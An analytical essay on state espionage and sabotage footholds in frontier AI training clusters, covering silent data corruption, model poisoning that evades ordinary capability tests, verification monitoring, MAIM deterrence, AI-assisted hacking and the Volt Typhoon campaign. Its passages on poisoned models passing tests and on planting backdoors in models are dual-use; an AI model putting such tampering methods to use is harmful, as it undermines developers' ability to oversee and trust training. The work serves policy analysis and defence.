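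A faulty chip sometimes returns a wrong answer without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite a report from Meta of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training, and an estimate from Google of one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini. They also obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on faulty and sound machines. The loss stayed similar, but the weights on faulty machines could drift away from those on sound ones. This drift wasn't necessarily harmful. When the researchers adapted existing models to new tasks, most of the faulty machines did about as well as the sound ones, but on some the loss jumped suddenly, and in a few cases this ruined the model.

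Later studies used small models and introduced the errors deliberately. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that some of the errors with the most lasting effect barely changed the loss when they happened, while the effects of more conspicuous errors mostly faded. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious could largely undo the damage.

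Recomputing a step also gives the laboratory a clue about the cause of a bad result. A temporary hardware fault should disappear the second time, whereas altered code or data would produce the same bad result again, as would an ordinary software bug. A saboteur who made the chips less reliable would leave much the same pattern as a batch of bad chips.

None of these hardware studies involved a saboteur. They show that serious errors can look like normal operation, which makes it plausible that deliberate ones could too, but they don't show how hard it would be to cause such errors on purpose in a well-run cluster.

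This uncertainty also affects laboratories whose models are perfectly healthy. Suppose engineers find an intruder who could have changed the training data at any time in the past two months. They test the model and it does well. How much should that reassure them? Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored an average of 58.5% on standard tests, against 58.3% for the clean one, so ordinary tests of ability would be no help. Say that the engineers use better tests, which catch tampering 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm, and that they started out thinking there was a 10% chance of tampering. After a clean result, the chance is

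$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 0.07.$$

With these invented numbers, passing tests of this quality lowers the estimated probability of tampering only from 10% to about 7%. Passing tests that catch 95% of tampering would lower it to about 0.5%.

If the laboratory knows when the intruder arrived, it can also go back to a checkpoint saved before then. If it kept protected copies of its data and code, it can compare them with what is on the cluster. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the bad documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. But inspection takes time, and a laboratory in a race may not have much. If it throws away two months of training to be safe, a spy who changed nothing has done as much damage as a saboteur. The victim's government might treat the lost months as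 an attack, whatever it believes about the spy's intentions.

### Monitoring from outside the network

To avoid all this, a government could try to learn what it needs without entering the laboratory's network. Researchers who study how states might verify AI agreements have compared ways to do this.

Satellites can reliably detect data centers of about 10 megawatts or more, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. Much below that, a data center's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Large sites also show up in electricity use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Sales records help to establish who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch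 AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

People can tell a government what the chips are for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) adds cooling technicians and hardware vendors to those who know something. These numbers may shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

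| Method | What it reveals | Main weakness | Does it permit theft or sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, construction and rough size of large sites | Small or hidden sites; no view of what the chips are doing | Neither, though images could guide a physical attack |
| Power use | A rough ceiling on the amount of computation | Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power | Neither from outside; access to a utility's network might permit sabotage of the supply |
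| Chip supply | How many chips a company or country has | Smuggling, shell companies and domestic production | Neither, if the evidence is trade and sales records |
| Human sources | Plans, progress, test results and intended use | Secrecy and small, carefully vetted teams | Both, if the source has access and is willing to use it |
| Intercepted communications | Plans, intended use and what staff are worried about | Encryption, and things that people don't write down | Theft of whatever staff send; sabotage if the messages give away passwords |
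| Network access | Potentially everything, including live progress and the weights | Defenders may find the intruder and expel it | Both |

Methods that work from outside the laboratory, such as monitoring power use, are not automatically harmless. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) mention in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a government might get its data on a foreign power grid through espionage. If that meant breaking into a utility, the dilemma would arise at the power company instead of the laboratory, and an intruder there looks even more like a saboteur.

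A government can learn the approximate size of a training run without access to the cluster, and it can often learn the run's intended use from people and messages. It needs deep access mainly to follow the run in detail as it happens or to run its own tests on the model. A government worried about a sudden breakthrough will badly want to do both, but one that mostly wants to know whether its rival is building at an unusual scale has little reason to enter the cluster.

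### Whether access could be limited to reading

If two governments agreed, they could probably build monitoring equipment that can't change what it monitors. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would measure physical quantities such as the power a chip draws. A power meter can't alter a checkpoint, but its readings would reveal little about the model. To keep the errors small, the governments might also need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of sensors.

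The same paper also describes network taps, devices that would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could check what the chips were computing. Each side would vet the devices beforehand. The strongest version would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and the data would have to be unencrypted or the key shared. Engineers already know how to build links that carry data in only one direction, so a tap need not be able to send anything back to the chips. But inspectors could still use it to steal secrets, because the data passing between chips can reveal a lot about the model. The proposed solution is to analyze the data on a computer that both sides have secured, which might give the inspectors only a yes or no.

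Monitoring features inside the chips could be more precise, but some of them could also switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues advise caution about tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any such use. They also acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

A covert intruder can't assure its target that its access is read-only without revealing itself. Even a complete list of its tools would prove little, since someone who could install one program can probably install another. Read-only access therefore seems possible under an agreement but nearly impossible to prove without one.

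Some strategies require both read and write access. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a world in which states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They note that this largely requires security weak enough for rivals to both see and sabotage each other's progress. A government that relied on such threats wouldn't want to give up its write access.

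### What investigators can learn about purpose

After an intrusion, investigators have the laboratory's logs, copies of the affected machines and whatever tools the intruder left behind. With good records, they can often establish which accounts the intruder used, which files it copied and whether it changed anything. They can also take the tools apart to see what they do, and a program that only erases disks is hard to explain as espionage.

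Finding no sign of changes is harder to interpret. An intruder with enough privileges can alter the logs, and few organizations record every time someone reads a file, so a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nothing was changed. Even a perfect record would cover only past activity. An intruder who has quietly read files for two months could be a spy, or a saboteur waiting for orders.

The intruder's location within the laboratory may be the most useful evidence of its purpose. The choice of a laboratory as the target is weak evidence, but the systems inside differ in what they offer a spy. In the earlier example, a government initially puts the chance of sabotage at 10% and acts if it is above 8%. If investigators find the intruder only in messages and documents, as they would in 70% of spying cases and 30% of sabotage cases, the chance of sabotage falls to about 4.5%, and the government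 can stop at expelling the intruder. If they find that the intruder could change checkpoints, as they would in 60% of sabotage cases and 20% of spying cases, the chance rises to 25%.

These percentages are also invented, and a saboteur who knew how investigators think would stay in the mail system for as long as possible. Still, they suggest that a state that just wants to watch should keep out of the systems that control training, and that a laboratory can make intrusions easier to interpret by separating those systems from the ones that only report on training. These measures would help less if the government thought losing the race would be a catastrophe. With ten times as much at stake, even an intruder in the mail system would meet the government's threshold for acting.

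## Strategic arguments for and against standing access as a deterrent

A state that has access to its rival's training runs can threaten them as well as watch them. MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, would turn this ability into a deterrent. A state could expect its rivals to sabotage any bid it made for AI dominance, and this expectation is supposed to stop it from trying.

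### What MAIM claims and recommends

The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. It predicts that if a state came close to building a superintelligence (a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work), its rivals would feel threatened whether or not that state could control the system, so they would act first. It also recommends that governments preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it safer. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, points out that critics have sometimes confused the forecast with the recommendation.

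The authors arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, which runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers and then wider hostilities. Spying on a developer's communications falls below the threshold for covert sabotage, and degrading a training run falls above it. This is a sensible ranking of acts, but one foothold may serve for both, and a victim often finds it before the intruder has done anything more than read. (A comment defending the paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, calls weight theft arguably a form of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two states.)

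The paper also advises governments to make it common knowledge that each side is ready to commit sabotage, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something worse.

A reasonable argument for standing access to a rival laboratory's network is that a state that can hack a data center has less reason to bomb it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argue that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack each other even if nobody had ever thought of MAIM. They mention Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

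### Why the threat needs access in advance

A threat to sabotage a training run can deter a rival only if the state making it can carry it out before the run ends. A serious attack takes long preparation and a run may last only a few weeks, so a government that starts looking for a way in when it hears of an alarming run may not find one before the model is finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard this kind of preparation as routine. They say cyber commands need little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centers, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is their job even when the stakes are low. If this is right, it supports their argument that governments could carry out MAIM. It also makes every intruder more alarming, because more than the 10% of intruders in the earlier example will be preparing sabotage.

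Footholds in a rival's network are hard to keep. Engineers patch software, change passwords, replace machines and move work to new data centers, and any of these can shut out an intruder they never knew about. Barnett and Scher worry that a state could also run out of methods of attack, because each act of sabotage uses one up and each improvement in defense removes another, and that the deterrent would then fail. Before that point, unlike a state with missiles on submarines, a state down to its last foothold would have a reason to use it while it still could.

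The threat also has to be believable. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, lists seven conditions for deterrence. One is that the state making the threat must appear capable of carrying it out. A state can display a missile and still fire it later, but if it shows a rival the back door into its training cluster, the rival will close it.

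A state could rely on its reputation instead. Every government learned from Stuxnet roughly what the United States and Israel could do, but not what they could do next. Or a state could reveal one foothold to suggest that it had others, though its rival would then search for them. Delaney mentions an easier option, in which China claims to have planted a back door in an American model, whether or not it has. A laboratory would find this hard to disprove, because a clean test result may reveal little about tampering. But bluffing is so easy that the Americans might ignore a true claim as well.

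Hendrycks and Khoja say that ambiguity can help a deterrent. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has seemed willing to test the threshold. But rivals already know that the United States has nuclear weapons, so they are uncertain only about when it would use them. When a threat depends on hidden footholds, rivals can't be sure that the weapon exists.

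This creates a problem for the advice about common knowledge. A government can announce that it keeps access to its rival's laboratories, but it can't say where. Suppose that such announcements led a victim to think that half of all intruders were preparing sabotage, instead of 10%. With the same ambiguous evidence as before, the chance that a particular intruder was a saboteur would be about 53% instead of 11%, so intruders who were only watching would look much more dangerous. A defender of the advice could reply that a victim who expects footholds will recognize one as part of a standing threat and stay calm. This would be a real gain, but the victim would still have to guess whether the foothold was about to be used.

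### How many footholds a threat would take

An illustrative calculation gives some idea of the scale. Suppose that defenders have a 10% chance of discovering each foothold in any month, and that the discoveries are independent of one another. The chance that a foothold lasts a year is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28.$$

A threat with a 28% chance of still being usable isn't much of a threat, so the state places several. With $n$ footholds, the chance that at least one lasts the year is

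$$1 - (1 - 0.28)^n.$$

Six give about 86%, and seven give 90%. But a state that places seven should expect its rival to find about five of them within the year.

A victim would be right to see one of these footholds as preparation for sabotage. The danger is that they wrongly conclude the sabotage is about to start. If victims make this mistake in 10% of cases, another invented number, there is a 41% chance that it happens at least once in the year. If both states each keep seven footholds in the other's laboratories, the chance is about 65%. Most such mistakes might still lead to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest.

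Assuming that each foothold is discovered independently makes the plan look better than it is. A laboratory that finds one intruder will search for others, and if they all use the same tools it may find them together. In the extreme case where one discovery exposes all seven footholds, the chance that any lasts the year is about 1 in 7,000, compared with 28% for a single foothold. To get near the 90%, the state would need seven footholds that had little in common, which would be expensive.

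The 10% monthly chance of discovery could also be far too high or too low. If it were 2%, one foothold would have a 78% chance of lasting the year, two would be enough to meet the 90% target, and the victim would find fewer than one of the two on average. The argument against standing access is therefore much weaker if laboratories are bad at finding intruders.

### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

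Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could observe what they would need to for MAIM to work. His *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, notes that governments can track chips and data centers, but that a better algorithm may matter more and is harder to spot. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than its American rivals, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Governments could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China were stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a dash toward superintelligence and order sabotage.

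Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might happen faster than spies could report it, and that they would have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, some at several sites. Spying on these laboratories could itself cause escalation, because it would also help a rival catch up. He thinks China has had the easier job so far because security at American laboratories is lax. Chinese companies often publish their models, which gives American agencies some help.

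Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, so they are not an objection to MAIM in particular. This answers the objection only in part, because a government with a poor view of its rival will make mistakes under any policy, but more of them will end in an attack if the policy is preventive sabotage. The reply works only if governments would otherwise attack anyway, with less warning and less discussion. Abecassis asks why, in that case, we don't already see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Some sabotage may be secret, but a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it.

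Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive about speed. Their main example of a red line, an activity that would provoke sabotage, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They say most projections have this taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Delaney also thinks a rival would probably have time to notice. He points out that if progress were too fast, China might not see it coming, but if it were too slow, the United States might never gain a decisive lead, and China would have nothing to prevent.

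Still, a red line gives a rival time to respond only if the rival can see someone cross it. Abecassis argues that automated research will arrive gradually, as each new model does a little more of the work, so there may be no moment when a government can say the line has been crossed. A model trained to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its makers intended.

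Abecassis also finds the original paper's argument circular. The paper says that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they needn't rely on spying alone. But without inspections, a state can't tell when its rival has crossed the line, so it can't make a convincing threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguous red lines can still deter, and that governments can make them clearer by talking. This is a fair defense of imprecise red lines, but it doesn't explain how a government would enforce one it couldn't monitor. The only solution Abecassis sees is to threaten things other than dangerous AI projects until the rival allows inspections, which he calls a sort of blackmail.

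He proposes moving the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips, or to large concentrations of them. This would give up some of the benefits of AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja might object that it restricts much harmless work. But large data centers are visible by satellite, so a government enforcing this line would have much less need for a foothold in anyone's training cluster, at least for monitoring.

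### Whether sabotage would deter

Even if the government sees the danger in time, Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop the project. Developers can return to a checkpoint, and even Stuxnet seems to have affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a small sample of people playing a game, but it is some evidence that cyber sabotage alone could not stop a project.

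Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a sharper version of the objection in an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, while one that ignores the threat might keep it and, if sabotaged, ends up no worse off. So a state that badly wants superintelligence has little reason to give in unless the threat includes some further punishment, which would have to come from higher up the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greater.

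Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Spending money on protection would slow the rival down, and it might choose less dangerous methods of research. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The first two points seem right, though they defend MAIM as a way to slow a race rather than prevent one. The third is dangerous because treating protection as a sign of aggression makes a security dilemma worse. A laboratory trying to keep out thieves would take most of the same measures as one preparing a bid for dominance, and it might refuse foreign inspectors for commercial reasons.

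Wildeford and Delaney also question whether a government would dare to carry out the threat. They say the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja don't have a good answer to this. Their own example of a vague but successful deterrent is the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on infrastructure. If that threat protects the power grid, it might also protect a data center, in which case MAIM would not deter the United States.

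Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer on clear attribution, which Wildeford and Delaney had listed among seven features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM mostly lacks. They point out that nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, which requires knowing whom to strike, whereas MAIM works by spoiling the project. A laboratory that expects sabotage may give up even if it would never learn who was responsible. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous warning could come from anyone, and the rival may not recognize it as a warning if a training run fails for no obvious reason.

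Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole forecast. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage or attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25.$$

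These probabilities are personal judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. Delaney's estimate is far too low to make MAIM the default, but it is less informative about footholds. China could break into many American laboratories and keep its access ready without ever causing a six-month delay. This would count as a failure of the forecast, but the intrusions would be just as easy to misread.

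### Whether weak security is worth keeping

MAIM gives its supporters a reason to leave laboratories open to attack. Delaney, who doesn't commit himself to MAIM, says that anyone who prefers it to an American race should not pursue security level 5, the top of RAND's scale. Rivals could then see more of what was going on, and if they decided to stop a project, a cyberattack would be more likely to work and they would have less need for a missile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

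Deterrence is the best argument for tolerating intruders, but tolerating them creates other risks. Barnett and Scher, who favor an international halt instead, point out that security weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's work would still have to keep out criminals and terrorists. It is hard to see how to build this, because a flaw that lets in a Chinese intelligence service will let in anyone else who finds it. A laboratory with weak security would also be exposed to theft, which might matter more to it than sabotage.

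Katzke and Futerman described a related problem three months before the MAIM paper appeared. If China can keep up with an American superintelligence project through espionage, the project gains no lead. If espionage fails, China may conclude that force is its only option. Katzke and Futerman take this as a reason not to start the race. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back.

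In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0. (The paper's table seems to have the last two numbers the wrong way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.) If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, a state does better by holding back when

$$10p > 2p + (1 - p),$$

or when $p$ is above about 11%. This looks encouraging, but the 0 is a very mild way to score being at a rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman themselves treat as a worst case. If it were −100, the state would need to be about 93% sure of its rival. A government would need very good information to be that sure. Footholds could supply some of it, at least until the rival found them and became less sure in turn.

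RAND researchers have argued for strong security instead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM relies on a first strike. He and his colleagues had warned that this could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for an AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks.

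Mazarr's proposal depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step forces a rival to act. The proposal also has a gap, because he wants America to have the "maximum possible knowledge" of Chinese AI programs while hiding and hardening its own. If American agencies get that knowledge by breaking into Chinese laboratories, China will find intruders from a state that has promised not to attack, and it will have to decide how far to trust that promise.

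### How AI-assisted hacking changes the case

Nearly all of these arguments assume that breaking into a well-defended network takes a long time, which was becoming less true by 2026. The best-known evidence is a remark by Senator Mark Warner that Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find flaws in software, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks.

Warner made the remark at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, according to KIRO 7. He attributed it to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. According to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before their release, and The Economist quoted him accurately before people on social media dropped the context. The Economist had identified him as vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence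 Committee, and Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* then placed the remark at a hearing of that committee.

The government was testing its own systems with Anthropic's help, through Project Glasswing. An official told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time, as Capacity also reported. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and "broke into" may be his summary of "found flaws in". An authorized tester may also start with access that a foreign spy would first have to gain. Even so, finding serious flaws in classified systems within hours is remarkable, and a frontier laboratory can't assume that its own network is more secure.

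A state that can break in quickly has less need for standing access. In the earlier example, a state placed its footholds once and needed one to last a year. If it could break in again within a month of losing a foothold, it would need only one at a time, because each has a 90% chance of lasting a month. Its rival would then find about 1.2 footholds a year instead of five.

Defenders can use the same tools. Senator Elissa Slotkin urged the Pentagon to use Mythos to find gaps in its own security, Defense Daily reported. If this doubled the monthly chance of discovering each foothold to 20%, a state would need the number of footholds shown in the table for a 90% chance of having at least one left, either after a year or at the end of each month.

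| Monthly chance of discovery | Footholds placed once, to last a year | Found in the year | Footholds kept up by monthly replacement | Found in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 33 | 31 | 2 | 4.8 |

If a rival finds intruders quickly, a state relying on old footholds would need 33 separate ways into a laboratory, which is too many to maintain. A state that can also re-enter quickly needs only two, but its rival finds nearly five intruders a year, about as many as before either side had the new tools. Faster hacking therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the chances for a misunderstanding. Fast patching may help more than the table suggests, because a patch can shut out an intruder before anyone notices the intrusion and misreads it.

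Intruders also have work to do after they get in. Crashing a training run may take little more than an administrator's password, but quietly spoiling the model requires learning how the laboratory trains and checks it. AI may speed this up too, but until it does, subtle sabotage will need longer access than crude sabotage. A state that relied on quick entry would be more likely to threaten crude sabotage, which a laboratory can more easily notice and undo.

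The harm comes from the loss of warning. When attackers needed months to prepare, a laboratory that found no intruders after a thorough search of its network could be fairly confident about the next few weeks. If an attacker needs only hours or days, the same search is reassuring for only that long. A government in a crisis might then feel that it had to decide before it had any evidence of an attack.

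On the other hand, quick entry partly solves the credibility problem. A government can demonstrate a powerful hacking tool on its own computers, or let a senator talk about it, without revealing any foothold in a rival's network. It could then stay out of foreign training clusters and still have its threats believed. A rival with slower tools would not have that option, and would have even more reason to keep the footholds it had.

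## Documented footholds in infrastructure, from Volt Typhoon to AI data centers

The best public record of standing access comes from American utilities and telecommunications companies, where the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon kept footholds for years. US agencies concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage and published much of their reasoning. The case shows how one government judged an intruder's purpose and what it did after settling on the more alarming interpretation.

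### The Volt Typhoon case from 2023 to 2026

Microsoft (2023) exposed Volt Typhoon in May of that year. The group had been active since mid-2021 in Guam and elsewhere in the United States, with victims in communications, manufacturing, utilities, transportation, construction, shipping, government, information technology and education. The intruders rarely used malware. They signed in with stolen passwords, used the administrative tools already on the machines (a practice known as living off the land) and routed their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers to make it look ordinary.

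Microsoft's analysts had "moderate confidence" that Volt Typhoon was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In the same report, they wrote that the group's behavior suggested that it intended to spy and stay hidden for as long as possible. The analysts evidently considered these aims compatible, and they may have been right.

By February 2024 the US government was more confident. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI expressed "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning, or placing footholds in advance so that it could disrupt services later. They had confirmed intrusions at multiple organizations, mostly in communications, energy, transportation and water. Some footholds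 had apparently lasted at least five years, so the campaign probably began a couple of years before the date Microsoft gave.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan during a meeting in Geneva the previous December. The Americans in the room reportedly took this as a tacit admission and a warning. But the remarks were indirect, and Beijing still publicly denies involvement.

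In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) seized the web domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The platforms belonged to QTFY, a group that works for a company in Nanjing and is separate from Volt Typhoon.

Volt Typhoon was in the news again in October. When the US government disabled the group's network of hijacked routers in December 2023, the group was already building a replacement. *Silent Train* (2026), by Black Lotus Labs at the American telecommunications company Lumen, describes this replacement, which the lab had tracked for three years. The lab had notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications providers, defense contractors, satellite operators, universities with military ties, and companies in water, energy, rail and shipping. The intruders had concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas.

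The real number of victims may be higher. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told CyberScoop that the findings were not a "complete census" of the group's activity (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*).

### How US agencies concluded that the purpose was disruption

CISA and its partners argued that neither the targets nor the behavior matched ordinary spying. A water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign intelligence service, let alone for five years. Some victims were small organizations that mattered mainly because they provided critical services to larger ones or to important locations.

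Inside the networks, the intruders collected passwords, looked around and then did very little. They came back, sometimes for years, to make sure they still had working passwords. At one organization they probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years. Other files they took included diagrams and documents about industrial control equipment, such as electrical relays and switchgear.

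At one water utility, Volt Typhoon's hackers spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server next to the control systems. The server held saved connections that may have given them access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In one confirmed case, the hackers got into a control system and were in a position to move to a second.

Most of these facts have a less alarming explanation. A careful spy also keeps quiet and keeps stolen passwords current, and military planners like to know how an enemy's grid works even if they have no plan to switch it off. Such explanations are much less convincing when the facts occur together, at one organization after another.

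The running example from earlier sections shows how much the choice of target can contribute. Suppose again that 10% of intruders are preparing sabotage. Suppose also that 90% of saboteurs, but only 5% of spies, would go looking for a utility's control systems. The chance that an intruder who does so is preparing sabotage is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67.$$

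These numbers are also invented, but the result is far above the 11% for a back door and a mapped network at an AI laboratory, where the choice of target is almost no help.

The agencies drew on what they saw while responding to incidents at the victims. This is mildly encouraging because a laboratory could collect the same kind of evidence. But the agencies could compare many victims, whereas a government that finds one intruder in one laboratory has only that case to examine.

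Nothing that has happened since could confirm their conclusion. The group hasn't attacked, which is what one would expect whether it is waiting for a war or never intends to attack.

### The comparison with Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, broke into American telephone companies on a very large scale. In *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, a 2025 commentary for the British research institute RUSI, Ciaran Martin calls it "profoundly different" from Volt Typhoon. He describes Salt Typhoon as a strategic spying operation run for an intelligence service. He says Volt Typhoon belongs to the cyber unit of China's army and has laid "digital booby traps" for a confrontation with the West, most probably over Taiwan.

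Martin's account of who runs Volt Typhoon is hard for outsiders to check. *Advanced Persistent Threat Profile VoltFlax Typhoon* (August 2024), from EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents, recorded no available information on the group's composition or structure. The booby-trap image is also slightly misleading, because CISA and its partners found that the group rarely used malicious software and kept its access mainly through valid passwords. A stolen password is as useful for spying as for sabotage, unlike a disk-erasing program.

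The table sets the two campaigns beside a hypothetical intruder in a laboratory's training cluster.

| | Volt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon | Intruder in a training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the target offers a spy | Little at a water company, a lot at a defense contractor | The nation's calls and messages | Model weights, code and the progress of the run |
| What the access could also be used for | Disrupting power, water or communications | Possibly disrupting telephone service | Ruining the run |
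| How US officials read the purpose | Preparation for sabotage | Espionage | Hard to tell from the target alone |

US agencies told spying from preparation for sabotage, or at least reached a confident view, using fairly ordinary evidence, so the claim that nobody can tell them apart is too strong. Buchanan and Cunningham had allowed for this when they said that breaking into a power station's controls suggests more than spying. Their argument is strongest for targets worth both stealing from and sabotaging, such as AI laboratories.

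The distinction between spying and pre-positioning has also become less clear for Volt Typhoon itself. In 2024 the agencies agreed with security companies that the group was mostly not removing data. By 2026 its known victims included defense contractors and satellite operators, which hold data worth stealing, and the Lumen researchers had seen it take documents about military operations. "I think it's a combination of the two," Horka told Zetter (2026) in *Silent Train*. *Major Cyber Incident*, EuRepoC's summary of the case by Bamber and Shelley (2026), still calls it an espionage campaign but notes that analysts assessed it as pre-positioning.

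QTFY is even harder to classify. Greig's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (2026) reports that the main users of its tools were China's Ministry of State Security and its army, which Martin's account treats separately. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists three Energy Department laboratories, several power companies, a water district, hospitals, universities and defense contractors among the targets. Cybersecurity Dive described the purpose as "espionage and other activity".

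QTFY's scanner handled more than two million tasks on a single day in 2024, and scanning that much of the internet will turn up some water districts even if no one is looking for them. Their presence is therefore weaker evidence of sabotage than Volt Typhoon's interest in water companies was, though perhaps it should still count for something.

QTFY's members also bought and sold access to victims' networks, so a foothold opened by a spy could end up with a saboteur. In that case, even understanding the spy's intentions perfectly would not protect the victim. The route of the traffic would not reveal who was behind an intrusion either, because different groups share the same relays. *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026), from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, describes QTFY's relay network as a service that various Chinese groups have used.

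### Chinese denials and American footholds

Beijing denies that Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state. In April 2024 a foreign ministry spokesman said the group was a ransomware gang, and Chinese cybersecurity bodies have since accused US intelligence agencies of inventing the story. Chinese critics have also asked what evidence ties the group to their government. The question is fair, because CISA and its partners wrote at length about what the intruders did and very little about how they identified them. The Geneva meeting, if the Journal's sources described it correctly, is evidence against the denial.

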